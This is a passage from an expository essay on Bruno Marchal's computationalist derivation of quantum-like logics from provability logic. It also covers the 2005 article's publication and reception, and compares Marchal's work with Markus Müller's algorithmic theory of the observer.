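| Bp & ¬B¬p & p | The machine bets on p correctly | X1* |

Because the machine is sound, each variant is true of exactly the same sentences as Bp. But the machine cannot prove this, so the variants obey different logics. The second variant is meant to express probability 1. If p is certain, ¬p should not be, but plain provability does not guarantee this because the machine cannot prove its own consistency. The second variant therefore adds the condition ¬B¬p, which does guarantee it.

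To bring in the dovetailer, Marchal restricts the letters to Σ1 sentences. These have the form "there is a number n such that P(n)", where a program can check P for any given n. "This program eventually reaches this state" is an example. If such a sentence is true, the machine can prove it by finding the number and checking it. This adds the axiom p → Bp, for letters only. Marchal credits Albert Visser with proving that the enlarged versions of G and G* are also complete.

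Now write □p for Bp & ¬B¬p, and ◇p for ¬□¬p, which works out as "Bp or ¬B¬p". Suppose a Σ1 sentence p is true. The machine proves p, so it also proves Bp, and therefore proves ◇p. Since it is consistent, it does not prove ¬◇p. Hence

p → □◇p.

This is the formula p → B¬B¬p with B replaced by the new variant. Marchal calls it the "Little Abstract Schrödinger Equation" because of its role in quantum logic.

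Quantum logic differs from classical logic in how "and" and "or" combine. Suppose an electron's spin points right. In quantum logic, "up or down" is true of every electron, so "right and (up or down)" is true of this one. But no electron's spin points both right and up, or both right and down, so "(right and up) or (right and down)" is false. The two statements are equivalent in classical logic but not in orthologic, a minimal form of quantum logic.

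In 1974 Robert Goldblatt translated orthologic into a modal logic. His translation replaces each letter p with □◇p and each negation ¬A with □¬A, and leaves "and" unchanged. An inference is valid in orthologic exactly when its translation is valid in the modal logic whose special axioms are □p → p and p → □◇p.

Marchal's three logics contain both formulas, so he applies the translation in reverse to get three "arithmetical quantum logics". He calls the modal logics "quasi-quantum" because they have p → □◇p only when p is a sentence letter and may lack the rule that □A is a theorem whenever A is. Goldblatt's theorem therefore doesn't apply to them directly. Marchal also suggests that the formulas in Z1* that the machine cannot prove describe sensations, since they would be true of what the machine observes, but it could not communicate them.

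In 2004 Marchal did not know whether these logics were orthomodular. In an orthomodular logic, if p implies q, then q is equivalent to "p, or q and not p". Actual quantum propositions obey this law, but orthologic doesn't guarantee it. The translation of it in the survey *Quantum Logic* requires a stronger modal logic. Marchal also left open whether his logics violate Bell's inequality, a limit on correlations between distant measurements that quantum systems exceed. Four years later, he wrote that this violation and the no-cloning theorem were both easy consequences of the hypothesis. He gave a rough reason for no-cloning, that matter depends on infinitely many computations, but none for the violation of Bell's inequality.

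A more basic problem was that Marchal had defined Z1* through its translation into the logic of B, without giving it axioms of its own. Eric Vandenbussche found axioms for Z1* and three related logics in an unpublished manuscript of 2005, and Marchal first explained the solution in print in *The Universal Numbers. From Biology to Physics* (2015). The axioms make it easier to compare Z1* with other logics, but they alone do not settle the questions about orthomodularity or Bell's inequality. In the abstract of the 2015 article, Marchal still writes that the work "can lead" to a comparison with quantum logic.

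### Whether the resemblance is evidence

Marchal called his result an "embryo of a confirmation". An abstract from IRIDIA (2013) went further and described the mechanist assumption as "partially tested".

However, the resemblance to orthologic is weak evidence, because the same structure appears in many places. *A fundamental non-classical logic* (2022) describes Goldblatt's modal logic as the logic of all reflexive and symmetric relations, meaning relations that everything has to itself and that always hold in both directions. Looking alike is one such relation. If □p is true of a shade of colour when p is true of every shade that looks the same, Goldblatt's translation yields a model of orthologic without any quantum physics. In Marchal's case, p → □◇p follows in a few lines from the machine's ability to prove true Σ1 sentences.

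The result still has some value as a test, because it could have been different. Marchal had once thought, wrongly, that the distinctions in S4Grz1 would collapse. If all three derived logics had been classical, he would have had to explain why electrons do not obey them.

### What would refute the hypothesis

Marchal's test in 2000 was to compare the physics derived from the hypothesis with the physics we observe. If they differ, the hypothesis is false. A derived logic that implied Bell's inequality would fail the test, since experiments violate that inequality. A derived logic that lacked an observed physical law would also fail. By Visser's completeness result, any formula missing from Z1* is false for some choice of Σ1 sentences, so Marchal could not explain a missing law by saying that the machine had failed to prove it. He accepts this in the 2004 paper, writing that finding only part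 of physics would make the hypothesis false.

If there were a mismatch, it would be harder to say exactly what had failed. The derivation depends on the mechanist hypothesis, but also on treating Bp & ¬B¬p as certainty, using Σ1 sentences for the dovetailer's states and running Goldblatt's translation backwards. A defender of mechanism could give up any of these other assumptions instead. Marchal also says that the thought experiments point to Z1*, one of three candidate logics, and he would need to keep to that choice for a mismatch to count.

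The logics also do not describe masses, forces or the constants of nature. Marchal hoped that versions with quantifiers such as "for all" would be rich enough to define a quantum computer, but adding quantifiers makes G and G* undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every question about them.

In the 2017 thread, Marchal allowed that a failed test could also mean that we are living in a malevolent simulation or that there is "some magic at play". Scientists can usually ignore such possibilities, but Marchal can less easily ignore the first, because his sixth thought experiment depends on people being unable to tell a good simulation from reality.

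## Publication, readers and later work

Marchal had published parts of this argument before 2005. Standish traces the argument about the filmed brain to a 1988 conference paper and the universal dovetailer to one from 1991. In 1998 Marchal defended a doctoral thesis on computability, physics and cognition at the Université des Sciences et Technologies de Lille. His list of publications also includes a 1994 Brussels "thesis" (the quotation marks are in the list). In the memoir he promises to explain, "without hatred or a desire for revenge", why he defended his thesis in France.

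The Lille thesis won one of the newspaper *Le Monde*'s university research prizes for 1998, which came with publication by Grasset in Paris. Edgar Morin, who chaired the panel, urged the winners to write about the human and personal side of their work. Marchal wrote the memoir in response, beginning with his childhood fear of death. His publication list still gives the French original, dated 2000, as forthcoming. Standish and Kim Jones translated the memoir into English.

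In the memoir Marchal summarizes the thesis as "comp → reversal". If we are digital machines, physics follows from the psychology of machines rather than the other way round. By physics he means only what every observer could observe, so he counts the existence of the moon as geography, not as a law of physics. He also concedes that a convinced materialist can take the proof as a reason to reject mechanism.

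Marchal presented the eight thought experiments and the provability logics in a 2004 invited talk, *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*. The 2005 article is largely an introduction to computability with biological examples, and seems to have had a different purpose. Marchal had already co-written a paper on predicting protein structure in 1985, and his 1992 paper on amoebas and flatworms appeared in the proceedings of a conference on artificial life.

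### Two abstracts with the same title

Marchal gave a seminar with the same title at IRIDIA on 21 October 2005, about two months before the article came out. He made much stronger claims in the seminar's abstract than in the article's.

For the seminar, Marchal promised to sketch an "easy non constructive proof" that, if we are digital machines, the physical sciences are "*necessarily* derivable" from computer science. Such a proof shows that a derivation exists without producing one. He would then explain how he had made the proof constructive and obtained "an explicit derivation of a part of physics". He wrote that this part, a quantum logic "quite close to the empirical quantum logic", already confirmed the mechanist hypothesis without proving it.

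In the article's abstract, Marchal writes only that new relations "should exist" between computer science, biology and physics if we accept certain hypotheses about the mind, and that computer science makes these hypotheses testable. He does not mention a derivation of physics, a quantum logic or a confirmation there.

The journal had already accepted the article when Marchal gave the seminar, so he probably had not changed his mind. In the seminar he was describing his main result to colleagues, while in the article he was introducing a subject to strangers, and he may well make the stronger claims in its last section. The cautious claim that his hypothesis is testable is easier to defend, because a hypothesis can be testable even if nobody has yet tested it well. The claim that it has been confirmed depends on a resemblance to quantum logic that many structures outside physics share.

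### The journal

*Physics of Life Reviews* is an Elsevier quarterly that began in 2004, so Marchal's article appeared in its second volume. According to the publisher, the journal covers the physics of living systems and related fields such as artificial life, robotics and artificial intelligence, "from genetics to mind". The editors want reviews that a non-specialist can follow, and they accept "sometimes controversial accounts" of recent work. They use "physics" to mean the method of finding fundamental principles, building a mathematical model and making predictions that experiments can check.

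If the editors had the same policy in 2005, the article probably appealed to them because Marchal assumed almost no mathematics, discussed reproduction and regeneration, and ended with a claim about testing.

The journal now ranks third of 235 in general agricultural and biological sciences and eleventh of 248 in general physics and astronomy, according to LetPub, a company that sells editing services to scientists. These ranks use CiteScore, a measure of how often other publications cite a journal's recent papers. They are of little use for judging the journal's standing in 2005, when it was about a year old and had hardly any record.

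A conceptual article would fit in the journal today. In 2025 it published "Thoughts and thinkers: On the complementarity between objects and processes", by Chris Fields and the biologist Michael Levin, which is listed in the Levin Lab's *Peer-Reviewed Papers*. A long 2019 article in the journal by Levin and other colleagues treats the growth of an organism's shape as a form of statistical inference, which is fairly close to Marchal's interest in how a flatworm rebuilds itself. But these articles draw on physics, statistics and neuroscience, and Marchal's reliance on computability and provability logic still looks unusual beside them, although a handful of recent titles is limited evidence.

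*Physics of Life Reviews* also publishes commentaries on some of its articles. In November 2023 it carried at least two on "Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things", an article by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues. In one, Zahra Sheikhbahaee and three co-authors set out to evaluate the claims of Friston's free-energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things persist by keeping their sensations predictable. Levin's group replied in the journal to comments on its 2019 article.

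Marchal's article passed peer review, which suggests that the referees found it competent and suitable for the journal, but their names and reports are not public. They would have had little trouble checking the theorems about programs, which were decades old. Checking the step from provability to quantum logic takes a specialist in modal logic, and judging whether experience needs physical activity takes a philosopher of mind. The editors of a journal about the physics of life may not have consulted either. Even a referee who checked everything would have approved only a conditional argument, which leaves open whether we are digital machines. The *Le Monde* prize is even weaker evidence, since a panel can reward a thesis for being bold and interesting without checking its proofs.

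### Readers of the article

Searches in December 2026 found no published review or critique of the article, no comment on it in the journal and no citation count. The searches were brief and may have missed some of these. The lack of comments may also be because the journal did not publish any in its early years, since the commentaries described above all date from the past decade.

People who cite Marchal tend to cite his other work. Standish, a sympathetic reader who goes through the argument in detail, refers to the papers of 1988, 1991 and 2004 but not to the 2005 article. The 2004 paper is probably more useful for following the argument, since it sets out the thought experiments one by one and Marchal put it on his website. Standish also co-translated the memoir, and so is not a very independent witness to how far the ideas had spread.

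Most of the known debate took place on the Everything list, an internet mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. Subscribers argued with Marchal for years about duplication, Maudlin's machines and whether arithmetic could produce experience. These exchanges suggest that people took his ideas seriously enough to dispute them, but they concern his argument in general, and no thread about the 2005 article has turned up. Marchal also taught much of the article's material on the list, including Church's thesis in 2007 and 2009 and the combinators in 2018.

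Marchal published in a life-science journal again ten years later, with *The Universal Numbers. From Biology to Physics* in *Progress in Biophysics and Molecular Biology* (volume 119, pages 368 to 381). He announced the article on 28 December 2015, writing that the problem Vandenbussche had solved was the first open problem in the Lille thesis, and that the article also stated the problems still open. He said the publisher had made it free for a month, and invited questions. One archived copy of the announcement has 29 views and no replies, but he sent it to two mailing lists, so there may have been replies on the other.

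### Müller's theory of the observer

The physicist Markus Müller starts from much the same question as Marchal's traveller: what will I see next? In *Law without law*, Müller (2017) tries to explain why there seems to be an external world without assuming that there is one. *Quantum* published the paper in 2020.

Müller describes an observer at a given moment by a finite string of 0s and 1s, which stands for everything in the observer's memory, conscious or not, together with what the observer is perceiving. At each step the string gains one bit. To find the chance of each bit, imagine feeding a universal machine with random bits from coin tosses, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the string x. A particular program of length L comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so strings with short programs have a high M. If the observer's string is now x, the chance that the next bit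 is 1 is

P(1|x) = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Observers are therefore more likely to see whatever continues their past in a simple way. Müller proves that if a program can check a regularity, and the regularity has held for long enough, it will probably continue to hold. He argues that observers' experiences should usually behave like the output of a simple, partly random process, which they will call the external world. Tracing this process backwards leads to ever simpler states and finally to a beginning, which he compares to the Big Bang.

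Müller's theory addresses the problem of how to weight an observer's possible futures, which Marchal had not solved. Marchal hoped to derive the weights from the mechanist hypothesis, while Müller postulates them. Müller's weights depend on which universal machine one uses, though Standish, who proposed similar weights for the dovetailer, holds that his do not. Müller accepts as predictions only what holds for every choice of machine. As a result, his theory gives no definite probability for the next bit.

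Müller applies the theory to Boltzmann brains, which random fluctuations assemble for a moment, complete with false memories. Suppose the universe contains one ordinary person, Bob, and 10⁹⁰ Boltzmann brains that are in exactly Bob's state and about to experience chaos. Müller argues that Bob should still expect his ordinary life to continue, because the chances depend only on the string, not on the number of copies, and an ordinary continuation is much simpler. By the same reasoning, nine identical simulations of Moscow would not make a traveller nine times as likely to wake up there as in a single simulation of Washington.

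The two theories also differ on how much of physics they could explain. Marchal expects every sound machine to find the same laws. In Müller's theory, an observer will probably find simple laws, but which ones is partly a matter of chance.

Forgetting complicated Marchal's search for the weights, and it is also a problem for Müller. Müller's strings only grow, so his observers never forget anything, and he calls his postulates "deficient" for this reason.

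Müller does explore what might happen if a string could also lose its last bit. Suppose Alice takes part in a test of Bell's inequality, and in half the runs her state returns to what it was before the run. Her future depends only on her present state, so she can never discover that those runs took place, and the experiment starts again for her. She remembers only some of the runs, and this selection can make ordinary correlations look stronger than they are. In Müller's example, a quantity that Bell's inequality limits to 2 reaches 4, while quantum systems reach at most 2√2, or about 2.83. Forgetting could therefore explain violations of Bell's inequality, but not the quantum limit on them.

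Müller admits that this part involves "a fair amount of speculation and handwaving". In the abstract of a 2019 version, he wrote that the theory "predicts some basic phenomena of quantum theory", but in the published abstract he says only that these phenomena "might be understood as consequences of this framework". Marchal's two abstracts differ in a similar way, but by more.

Müller cites Marchal's 1988 and 1991 papers, but not the 2005 article. He cites them, along with work by Hans Moravec and Max Tegmark, for "quantum suicide", the idea that someone facing a deadly device triggered by a quantum event would always experience surviving, because some branch of the universe contains a survivor. He thinks such ideas probably do not work in his theory. The citation shows that he knew of Marchal's early work, but it is not evidence that he built on it.

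Müller's later, less technical paper, *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), resembles Marchal's work even more closely. In it, Müller imagines a dying patient who has paid for a brain scan and asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor, a physicalist, dismisses this as a non-question because the patient already knows everything that will happen in the world. Müller thinks the question has an answer, but that only the patient can check it. Asking the simulated person would not help, because they would say yes either way. Marchal had made the same point about the sceptic who stays behind in Brussels. Both hope to deal with this problem by testing their theories on ordinary physics, then trusting them in cases that only the person involved can check.

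Müller has also debated his theory with a critic in a joint paper. In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher who believes in an external physical world, objects to the whole framework and to its treatment of Boltzmann brains, and Müller responds. They agreed to count the collaboration as a success only if McQueen conceded that new arguments met an objection, or Müller conceded that the theory needed new concepts or revision. They report that the collaboration met this condition and that the objections led to changes in the theory, but they still disagree about whether the external world is fundamental.
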